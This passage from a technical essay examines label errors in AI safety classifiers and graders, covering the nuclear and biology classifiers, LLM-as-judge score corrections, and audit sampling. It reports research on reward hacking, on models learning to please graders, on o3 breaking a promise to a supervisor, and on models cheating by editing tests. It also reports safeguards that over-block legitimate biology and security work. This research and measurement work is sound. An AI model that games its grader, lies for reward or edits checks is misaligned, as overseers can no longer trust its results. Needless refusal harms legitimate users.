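The evidence for fewer mistakes is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues compare their newest design's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The newest design's rate is about a third lower than that, and slightly higher than those of the two middle designs. Most of the fall from 0.38% must have causes other than the new design, such as different thresholds, rules or traffic. The newest design had only one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. With so few failures, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8 per 100,000, which is higher than the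 oldest design's measured rate.

The refusal rates include correct refusals, so the share of traffic wrongly refused must be lower. But the classifier may refuse biologists and chemists far more often than the average over all traffic. If 1% of requests concern biology or chemistry and all the refusals are among those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% means the classifier refuses 5% of them.

### The nuclear classifier, from test to real conversations

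Experts can contribute to such a system without labelling its training data one item at a time, as they did for Anthropic's nuclear classifier. According to Anthropic, staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment. The agency then provided a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy, in addition to the example prompts behind the artificial test. It also checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

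The agency wrote its list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, so the list would omit any warning sign that had to stay secret. Anthropic's staff would have no way of knowing what was missing. The agency's experts could notice the gap when they checked the results, but only if a test prompt happened to involve the missing sign.

On the artificial prompts, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful ones and had no false positives. Overall accuracy was 96.2%. These figures reveal the make-up of the test, because every error was a miss:

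share of prompts that were harmful = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) = 73%

FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 prompts. If it used exactly 300, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless content would have a 44% chance of flagging none of those 81 harmless prompts, but it would flag about 1,000 of 100,000 harmless conversations.

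When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier produced false positives in real traffic, flagging some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic acknowledges that its artificial prompts were clear examples of harmful or harmless exchanges, while real conversations often fall in between. The test's harmless examples may have included plenty of questions about reactors and medicine but too few about current events.

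A second system caught these errors by summarising several flagged conversations together, which provided the missing context. There was time to do this because Anthropic used the classifier to monitor a portion of its traffic. If the classifier had blocked replies immediately, users would have lost their answers before the second system could catch the errors.

Anthropic says the classifier works well on real traffic. As an example, it says the classifier caught dangerous prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. But those prompts were deliberately alarming, so they were probably more like the artificial test than like a cautious attacker's questions. Anthropic's account includes no detection rate for real traffic.

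### Classifiers that read the policy each time

Some classifiers need no training examples for a new policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, is a language model that reads a developer's written policy along with the text it judges. If a rule turns out to be ambiguous, the developer can rewrite it and use the new version immediately.

Giving a model a written policy to apply avoids wrong labels in policy-specific training data, but the policy may still omit topics, and the model may misread a vague rule. The model's earlier training also affects its decisions, as Chance and Chang found when Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed slurs that its policy did not forbid. Developers still need labelled examples to test the policy, and errors in those labels can lead them to choose the wrong wording.

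Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model given written instructions. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer ordinary conversations and cost less to run. Today's models are much more capable, so the gap in accuracy may have narrowed, but running a large model on every message is still expensive.

### Probes and the examples they learn from

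Probes use much less compute, but they need training labels. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had only 3,175 prompts, including 1,928 short attack requests that security experts had selected and labelled.

The training set contained no long prompts, because processing them would have made training far more expensive. The table compares three probes with two Gemini models that followed written instructions:

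| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Standard probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Standard probe, long prompts added to training | 0.6% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Redesigned probe, short prompts only | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

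The standard probe missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of long ones, an example of a coverage gap. Adding long prompts to the training set fixed the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. A redesigned probe, which scores short stretches of a prompt and uses the highest score, did almost as well without training on long prompts.

Closing a coverage gap usually requires new examples. This gap could be closed without them because the long prompts contained the same sort of request as the short ones, surrounded by other material. A new design would be much less likely to help with a type of attack the experts had never included.

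The results for harmless security requests are less certain. The percentages are consistent with a test of 149 such requests, of which Gemini 2.5 Flash would have flagged 21 and the redesigned probe 10. Kramár and colleagues also suspect that wrong labels in the test data explain some of the apparent errors. They tried eight other sets of instructions for the Gemini classifier and found no significant improvement, so rewriting a policy is not always an easy fix.

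Some false alarms reflect the developers' priorities. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary requests at 50, the miss rate at 5, and the false alarm rate on harmless security requests at 2. Wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary requests therefore counted as much as wrongly flagging 25% of harmless security requests. This weighting makes sense for a product that few security professionals use, but those professionals will be blocked more often even if every training label is correct.

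Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on conversations that were generated from rules and scored by a larger classifier. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. Its scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a separate classifier worked well. But both learned from the same kind of data, so neither would have had examples of a topic that the rules omitted.

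| Type of classifier | Label errors it avoids | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples generated from rules | Slips by tired human labellers | Omitted topics, misread rules, unrealistic examples |
| Reads a policy each time | Wrong labels in examples made for that policy | Omitted topics, vague rules, habits from earlier training |
| Probe trained on experts' labels | Misreadings by a model labeller | The experts' own mistakes, missing topics and formats |
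| Probe trained on another classifier's scores | Slips by tired human labellers | The other classifier's systematic errors and gaps |

### Biologists and security researchers who get blocked

False alarms became a public issue in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone. If a classifier flags a request to Fable, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

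Anthropic intended many of these false alarms. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its security classifiers have a "safety margin", which means they block some requests that are probably harmless to catch more of the harmful ones. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous model. After Amazon researchers reported a weakness, it trained a new security classifier, which it said would flag ordinary coding and debugging more often. Anthropic reports that US government testers called the safeguards extraordinarily strong, but strength against attacks doesn't measure how many legitimate users the safeguards block.

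The company went further in biology, where it blocked almost all queries when it launched Fable 5. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reported that harmless requests were triggering the safeguards and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

The repair shows the main advantage of using rules as the seed set, which is that the company could rewrite them, whereas a team with a hand-labelled set would have had to find and relabel thousands of examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote its rules over several weeks to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

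An 85% reduction doesn't show how often the classifier still blocks people. If 90% of biology requests had led to a fallback at launch, 13.5% would still do so. In August, Anthropic applied the figure to all biology fallbacks, but its *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The second description leaves out professional research, where the classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design as intended.

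Fable 5.1, released in September, reduced security interventions by about 60% per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of that reduction came from a rule change. Anthropic began allowing people to use Fable to find software vulnerabilities, and the classifier had correctly flagged those requests under the old rules. The 60% figure therefore reflects both better classification and a narrower definition of what the classifier should flag. The classifiers still redirected some legitimate security work, including penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission.

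Even after these changes, the safeguards were more likely to intervene than those on Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described the interventions as a major source of criticism among developers. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

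Fable 5.2 followed in November and blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. The fall in blocked requests can't confirm this, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests. Anthropic would need to show that the detection rate had stayed the same on a test that included new kinds of harmful request.

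Better labels can't solve the whole problem. Developing a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. As with reclaimed slurs, the text alone doesn't show who wrote it.

Anthropic vets some users and gives them different safeguards. It invites organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, offers safeguards designed for professional research and keeps the other safeguards in place. Security teams can apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which also covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

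These programmes provide information that no labelled conversation contains, but vetting can also go wrong. An approved organisation may employ someone who intends harm, and a student or independent researcher may have no organisation to apply through. When Mythos 5.1 launched in September, it was available only to a set of US organisations, so a vaccine researcher elsewhere had to use the less capable model even if their work was harmless.

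## What do a grader's errors do to safety scores and to training?

When a classifier wrongly blocks a chatbot's reply, the user usually notices. A grader's mistakes are harder to see because developers add up its judgments to measure how often a model misbehaves, or use them as rewards to train the next model.

Developers set up a grader much as they set up a model labeller, by adjusting a language model until its verdicts mostly match people's labels on a few hundred responses. The grader then judges many thousands more responses that nobody reads. The labelled responses are the grader's seed set and often the only evidence of its accuracy.

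### Why the raw score misleads

Suppose a grader flags 80% of the responses in which a model misbehaves (its recall) and passes 95% of the acceptable ones (its specificity). Model A misbehaves in 2% of its responses. Out of 10,000 responses, the grader flags 160 of the 200 bad ones and 490 of the 9,800 acceptable ones, so the measured misbehaviour rate is 6.5%. About three-quarters of the flags are false alarms.

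Model B misbehaves in 4% of its responses, but its acceptable responses cause fewer false alarms, perhaps because it writes more plainly. The grader's specificity on model B is 98%. It flags 320 of the 400 bad responses and 192 of the 9,600 acceptable ones, and reports a rate of 5.1%. Model B therefore looks safer than model A, although it misbehaves twice as often. Grading more responses would not help, because these errors don't average out. In general:

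reported rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

With its error rates on model A, the grader overstates any true rate below 20% and understates any above it. False alarms also make changes look smaller. If model A's true rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the reported rate would rise only from 6.5% to 8%.

### Correcting the score

Rearranging the equation gives the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

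For model A, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. To use it, developers have to estimate the grader's recall and specificity from a calibration set, which is a set of responses that both people and the grader have judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of this set. When the grader has scored a very large number of responses, the standard error is approximately:

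√[(1 − *t*)² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* + *s* − 1)

Here *t* is the true rate, *r* the recall and *s* the specificity. The calibration set contains *m*₀ acceptable responses and *m*₁ bad ones.

Suppose people label 100 bad responses and 100 acceptable ones, and the grader flags 80 of the bad ones and five of the acceptable ones. Even if the grader then scores 100,000 of model A's responses, the 95% interval for model A's true rate of bad responses runs from 0 to 6.6%. The interval includes 0 because five false alarms in 100 are compatible with a false positive rate of 6.5%, which would explain the whole reported rate even if model A never misbehaved.

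Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the acceptable responses, so people should label more of those. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind to get rough error rates, then dividing the remaining labels using this ratio:

*m*₀ / *m*₁ = (1 / reported rate − 1) × √(false positive rate / miss rate)

For model A, the ratio is about 7 to 1, with 176 acceptable responses and 24 bad ones out of 200. The interval shrinks only slightly, to 0–5.8%.

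For rare misbehaviour, the team might do better without the grader. To estimate model A's rate to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 3,100 acceptable responses to calibrate the grader, but they could get the same precision by reading about 750 random responses from model A and counting the bad ones. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. If its recall and specificity are both 95%, the grader is more precise only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, and many kinds of misbehaviour are rarer than 6%.

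Correction can also make a good ranking worse. Lee and colleagues used graders to rank six chatbots and treated the order from people's votes as correct. With Gemini 3 Flash as the grader, the raw scores never gave the correct order in 100 trials, while the corrected scores gave it in 37. With GPT-4.1, the raw scores were right in 86 trials and the corrected ones in only 46, because the noise from the small calibration set outweighed the bias that the correction removed. When the team made the calibration set four times as large, the corrected scores were right in 75 trials and the raw ones in 61.

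### When two models share a calibration set

A team that compares many models may want to label one calibration set and use it for all of them. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works when the calibration and test sets have different shares of bad responses, as long as the grader's recall and specificity are the same in both. Models A and B don't meet this condition. Correcting model B's score with model A's specificity gives (0.0512 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 0.16%, so model B appears to misbehave less than a tenth as often as model A. The uncorrected scores already put the two models in the wrong order, and dividing by 0.75 widens the gap between them.

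*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
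| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, one shared calibration set | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, a separate set for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, a separate set for each model | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, Gemma was slightly better, but the shared calibration set made it look far worse, with an interval that excluded the true difference. Separate calibration sets avoided that mistake but gave an interval too wide to be useful.

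PPI++ starts from human labels on a random sample of the model's own responses and uses the grader only to adjust the result:

estimate = rate found by people in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate on the sample)

PPI++ gives the grader's labels a weight, λ, that shrinks towards zero when the grader is poor, which limits the harm a bad grader does. Even so, its estimate of Gemma's lead in biology was too high.

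Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index (recall + specificity − 1) for each model. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. In biology it was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, a clear warning against sharing a calibration set between them. In mathematics the values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared set still gave a confidently wrong answer. A similar index for both models therefore does not guarantee that sharing is safe.

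### Responses of a new kind

All these methods can fail when a model misbehaves in a way that the calibration set doesn't include. Suppose model A misbehaves in familiar ways in 2% of its responses. A new version does too, but it also misbehaves in a new way in another 2%, which the grader never flags. The reported rate falls from 6.5% to 6.4% and the corrected rate falls from 2% to 1.9%, although the true rate has doubled to 4%.

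A fresh random sample of the new version's responses would probably reveal the problem, if it were large enough. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use such a sample without requiring exact values for the grader's error rates. Their method has three steps:

1. People label a small random sample of the model's responses, and the grader labels both that sample and a much larger one.
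2. The team calculates a plausible range for the grader's recall and another for its false positive rate. If the grader flags five of 100 acceptable responses, for example, the false positive rate is probably between about 3% and 9%.
3. A program finds the combination of true rate, recall and false positive rate that best explains all the verdicts, while keeping the two error rates within their ranges.

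The limits introduce a small bias but make the estimates vary less. In a test that estimated how often a chatbot gave unsafe replies, the method's average squared error was about 9% lower than the best existing methods achieved. A version that handles the grader's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced this error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. The false positive limit matters most when misbehaviour is rare. At a true rate of 2%, a small mistake in that limit causes 49 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the limit on recall.

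*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) instead corrects the grader's confidence separately for many groups of responses, such as long answers or answers from the grader's own model family. Developers can name the groups, but the method can also correct errors on groups they haven't thought of, provided the errors follow a pattern in the numerical features that represent the text. The paper proves that a grader can be perfectly calibrated overall and still be biased on a group whose pattern those features miss.

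| Method | What it assumes about a new kind of response |
|---|---|
| Corrected score, as in Lee and colleagues | The grader's error rates on it match those in the calibration set |
| One calibration set for several models, as tested by Fiedler | The grader's error rates are also the same for every model |
| PPI++ | It appears in the human-labelled sample about as often as in the model's responses |
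| Limits on error rates, as in Shen and colleagues | The same as PPI++, and the true error rates lie within the limits |
| Correction by group, as in *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* | Developers name it, or its errors follow a pattern in the available features |

Old calibration sets become less reliable as models improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, mostly for mathematics and programming. In one study, a grader caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

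### What happens when a model trains on the verdicts

Errors in a score leave the graded model unchanged, but errors in a reward change how the next model behaves. Suppose developers train a model in rounds. In each round the model writes many responses, the grader passes or fails them, and the next model learns to imitate only those that passed. At the start, 5% of responses are of a bad kind that always passes, such as confident answers with invented sources. The rest pass half the time. Each round therefore doubles the odds of the bad kind:

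new odds = old odds × (pass rate of the bad kind / pass rate of the rest)

| Rounds completed | Share of the bad kind | Share of all responses that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 55% |
| 2 | 17% | 59% |
| 3 | 30% | 65% |
| 5 | 63% | 81% |

The pass rate rises every round, so developers who watch only that number would think the model was improving.

How much the bad kind spreads depends on why the other responses pass only half the time. The table assumes that each has a 50% chance of passing. If instead half are good and always pass, and half are poor and always fail, the first round removes all the poor ones. The bad kind then rises to about 10% and stays there, because the remaining responses pass as often as it does.

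Grader errors can do more harm in real training, because a change that makes one response more likely also affects others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a simplified model of training in which the grader passes every correct response and some wrong ones. The wrong responses can still become a larger share of those that pass. The more common they already are, the more they contribute to the reward, which favours further growth. Their share also tends to grow if the changes that make correct responses more likely than failing ones favour the wrong passing responses even more. If those changes favour the correct responses strongly enough, the wrong share shrinks.

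### What happens in experiments

The studies Gupta and Joshi review suggest that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs, much as with label errors in classifier training. Random errors mostly slow learning. When one team reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, a model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors. There are exceptions, including a Llama model that collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed.

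Errors that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In an experiment on arithmetic problems, a grader that wrongly passed answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar fault that worked only half the time did not have this effect. The odds formula would predict this if the fault gave wrong answers little advantage over the rest. In another study, a language model used as the grader tended to pass empty-sounding openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

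Chance also affects the outcome. In another experiment, five of ten training runs with the same grader collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The model has to happen to produce a response that exploits a fault before training can reinforce that behaviour. The simple calculation omits this step by assuming that 5% of responses already exploit the fault.

Reward models, which learn from labelled examples to score responses, have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi report that one model trained against a reward model lost 43% of its apparent gain when researchers reworded its responses. The model had partly learned a style that the reward model scored highly. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned during training to exploit its grader's false passes, until the developers added a separate check.

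Researchers disagree about how often training amplifies such errors. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one view that any cheating comes from the original model and that training tolerates a fair amount of grader error, and another that training makes cheating more common. In the paper's experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of grader errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart, so the number of errors fixed is a poor guide to how much a repair will help.

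*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) helps explain why a few errors can matter so much. In 814 training runs, small models were taught to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". The grader, often a language model, was supposed to give 1 point for a correct answer, half a point for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. When the grader wrongly passed a single answer, the trained model usually repeated that answer only for the same question.

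Errors spread much further when they affect a whole kind of question. The 750 training questions for one Llama model included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that it answered correctly. A strict grader rejected 11 of those answers. When tested on new questions about former-state capitals, the trained model said "I don't know" to 98% of those it had known before training. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

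To check the cause, Yue and Vance took a more lenient set of verdicts and changed only the 12 on answers about former states. Refusals on new questions rose from 5% when all 12 answers passed to 90% when all 12 failed. The trained model could also treat the two kinds of question more differently than its grader did. One grader rejected 84% of correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states, but the model trained on its verdicts refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

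Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem. Models trained with these graders and models trained with random rejections refused about the same number of questions they could have answered, but the first group's refusals were concentrated in particular subjects. Taking a majority vote of five graders didn't help, because the graders made similar errors. A safety grader that wrongly failed a dozen harmless answers about virology might likewise teach a model to refuse the whole subject, though Yue and Vance tested only trivia.

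### Models that learn to please the grader

A model could also learn something more general, which is to work out what its grader rewards and do that. This is hard to detect, because such a model behaves just like one that wants to help its users whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two:

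1. They generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a grader that prefers one behaviour and users or company leaders who prefer the opposite.
2. They made a second collection with the preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of a model on each collection.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much their behaviour differed.

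If the two copies differ in the direction the grader prefers, the model gives the grader more weight than the users or leaders. The team first tested the method on models it had trained to please a particular party, and the method identified the right party in most cases.

The team then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On questions of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. When the documents set users against company leaders, with no grader involved, the results changed much less from version to version.

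The results on honesty are more worrying. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it could finish the job only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

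A test that clearly rewarded honesty might therefore have made the later version look more honest than the earlier one, even though the later version was much more willing to lie when it expected a reward for finishing.

These experiments don't show that grader errors caused the change in o3, but results from two other models suggest that such errors can contribute. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained these models on programming tasks with a grader that the models could cheat by editing its tests. On one question of programming style, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

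The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways the team didn't intend. The team considered other explanations, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted well for the results.

A model that aims to please its grader would also undermine the score correction. The calibration set measures how often the grader catches ordinary misbehaviour, but such a model would tend to misbehave in ways that the grader misses. The grader's true recall on that model would then be lower than the recall measured on the calibration set, so the corrected score would be too low.

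Moya and colleagues prove that training records containing only the grader's verdicts look the same whether or not some of the passing responses are wrong. Developers therefore need another source of information, such as people who check a portion of the responses that passed. In the team's experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, until they used such checks to adjust the training.

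## How can an audit sample reveal errors that nobody labelled for?

By reading a random sample of the documents the classifier passed, people can find harmful content that the seed set left out. Because the sample is random, they don't need to know in advance what is missing. But harmful documents are so rare among the passed ones that people may have to read tens of thousands to find a few.

Checking flagged documents takes far fewer labels than looking for misses. In the running example, a classifier sorts 100 million documents, 100,000 of them harmful, and about one flagged document in 11 is harmful. A thousand labels on flagged documents would therefore give a reasonable estimate of precision, but no information about misses. Two corpora could have identical flagged documents while one had 5,000 harmful documents among the unflagged ones and the other had 26,250. Anthony and Salehzadeh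 Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that labels from the selected items alone cannot put a useful limit on the number missed.

### What a clean sample can show

Suppose the team draws 3,000 of the 98.9 million passed documents at random, and experts find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of the passed documents were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^3,000. It falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.1%. In general, when a random sample contains no harmful documents, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit:

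upper limit on the harmful share = 3 / number of documents drawn

A limit of 0.1% sounds reassuring, but 0.1% of 98.9 million is 98,900, nearly as many as all the harmful documents in the corpus.

| Random draws, none harmful | Misses that remain possible | Lowest recall that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 98,900 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 29,700 | 76% |
| 59,000 | 5,000 | 95% |
| 300,000 | 990 | 99% |

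The last column assumes that 95,000 of the flagged documents are harmful. The team would have to estimate that number too, and with 2,000 labels on flagged documents, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 13,500.

No audit procedure can do much better than random sampling. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that to rule out *m* misses among *N* passed documents, an audit must read on the order of *N*/*m* of them, even if labels on flagged documents don't count towards the total. For 5,000 misses, *N*/*m* is about 20,000, and the rule of three requires three times as many.

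A classifier also needs a recall well above 95% to pass such a test reliably. If 5,000 harmful documents get through, 59,000 draws will include three of them on average, and the chance of drawing none is only 5%. If 1,000 get through, the chance is still only 55%. Planning to find some harmful documents and estimate their share therefore makes more sense.

Now suppose the seed set has no lecture transcripts, so 26,250 harmful documents get through. A sample of 3,000 has a 45% chance of containing none of them. A sample of 59,000 would contain about 16, which implies a recall of about 73%, with a 95% interval of roughly 63–83%. About 13 of the 16 would be lecture transcripts, so the experts would also learn what kind of document the classifier mostly misses.

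With so few real finds, labelling mistakes can easily outnumber them. If the experts wrongly call one harmless document in 1,000 harmful, they will add 59 false finds to the 16 real ones. A second expert should recheck every find, which takes little time because there are so few.

At two minutes per document, 59,000 labels would take one person about a year. Audits take much less work when the target class is more common. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* let 375 million documents through without further checks, and it flagged about 3.9 million that were hazardous by the model labeller's standard. If experts using the same standard had spent about 100 hours checking 3,000 random documents that the list let through and found nothing hazardous, they could have concluded that it missed at most 375,000 hazardous documents and that its recall was at least 91%.

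The team has to finalize the classifier and the audit rules before looking at the audit labels, and it needs a fresh sample for each new version of the classifier. If it adds the 16 missed documents to the training set and then retests on the same sample, the result will probably look excellent even if the classifier is no better on other documents.

### Reading more where misses are likely

A team can reduce the cost by dividing the passed documents into groups, called strata, and reading a larger share of the groups where it expects misses:

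estimated misses = sum over all groups of (documents in the group × harmful share of its sample)

Suppose 2 million of the passed documents are about biology or medicine, and they contain 24,000 of the 26,250 misses. The experts read 3,000 documents from this group and 3,000 from the other 96.9 million. They would expect to find 36 harmful documents in the first group and probably none in the second, which gives an estimate of 24,000 misses. A simple random sample would need about 29,000 documents to give an equally precise estimate.

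But even if 3,000 draws from the larger group contain no misses, that group could still contain as many as 96,900. Stratifying the sample greatly reduces the number of draws needed to measure misses where the team suspects them, but barely reduces the number needed to rule them out everywhere else.

Grouping documents by the classifier's own score works badly if the missed content scores low, rather than just below the threshold where misses might be expected. Suppose the experts read 5,500 of the million highest-scoring passed documents and 500 of the other 97.9 million, and all 22,500 missed transcripts are in the low-scoring group. There is an 89% chance that the 500 include none of them, in which case the team would estimate about 3,750 misses and report a recall of 95%. If the 500 did include one, it would count as 195,800 misses, and the estimate would be far too high. Any single audit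 is therefore almost certain to be badly wrong, even though the method is right on average.

Grouping documents by features such as website, format, language, length or topic works better than grouping them by score. Lecture transcripts probably share a format and come from a few sites. A discriminator like those used in active learning could also pick out a group of documents unlike the seed set. Every group still needs a reasonable sample, because the team may have chosen the wrong features.

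### Weighting documents by their chance of selection

Strata are a special case of a more general method, in which each document can have its own chance of selection. Each harmful document in the sample then counts for one divided by that chance:

estimated misses = sum of (1 / chance of selection) over the harmful documents found

Suppose the team samples one in every 1,000 long documents and one in every 20,000 short ones, and finds four harmful long documents and one harmful short one. The estimated total is 4 × 1,000 + 1 × 20,000 = 24,000. A single short document accounts for 20,000 of that, so the team should treat the estimate cautiously.

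Weights can also make actively chosen labels usable for measurement. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for labels that people add one at a time. When the labelled set is small compared with the pool, the weight is approximately:

weight = 1 / (documents in the pool × chance of being chosen next)

If a document was ten times as likely to be chosen as it would be under random sampling, it counts for a tenth as much. The exact formula also accounts for documents leaving the pool once people have labelled them.

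Many active learning rules always take the highest-ranked document, so the others have no chance of selection. If a rule never selects some documents, the weighted estimate omits exactly the errors on those documents. In the running example, the estimate would leave out 22,500 misses if the rule never selected transcripts. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the rule's rankings into selection probabilities or sometimes choosing documents at random.

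Occasionally choosing a document at random removes the bias, but a precise estimate still takes many labels. Suppose one choice in ten is random, from a pool of 100,000. A document that the rule would never have selected gets a weight of about 10, while one that the rule did select gets a weight close to zero. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the random tenth, so 1,000 labels give an estimate about as precise as 100 random ones would.

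The guarantee also assumes that the classifier did not learn from the labels used to test it. If a team trains a classifier on actively chosen labels, it needs separate labels to test that classifier, though it can still use the original ones to test a different classifier. Farquhar and colleagues found that using the weights during training can make large neural networks perform worse, so the weights are mainly useful for evaluation.

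### Adding a model's labels

A language model can label many more documents than experts can. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine its labels with a small expert-labelled sample, without assuming that the model is accurate. The calculation is the PPI++ correction for a grader's score, with the model's labels given full weight:

estimate = model's rate on the large set − (model's rate on the expert sample − experts' rate on the expert sample)

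Suppose a model labels a million posts that a filter passed and calls 1.5% of them harmful. Experts label a separate random sample of 2,000 and find 1.2% harmful, while the model calls 1.8% of that sample harmful. The estimated share of harmful posts is 1.5% − (1.8% − 1.2%) = 0.9%. This is lower than the experts' 1.2% because the model called more of the sample harmful than of the million posts, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more harmful posts than usual.

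The 95% interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of the model's errors / expert labels + variance of the model's labels / model labels)

This interval is narrower than one from expert labels alone only if the model's errors vary less than the true labels do. For rare content, this requires more than half of the documents the model flags to be harmful. PPI++ avoids this problem by adjusting how much weight the model's predictions get. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, any fixed weight leaves the estimate correct on average, and a suitable one makes it at least as precise as an estimate from expert labels alone.

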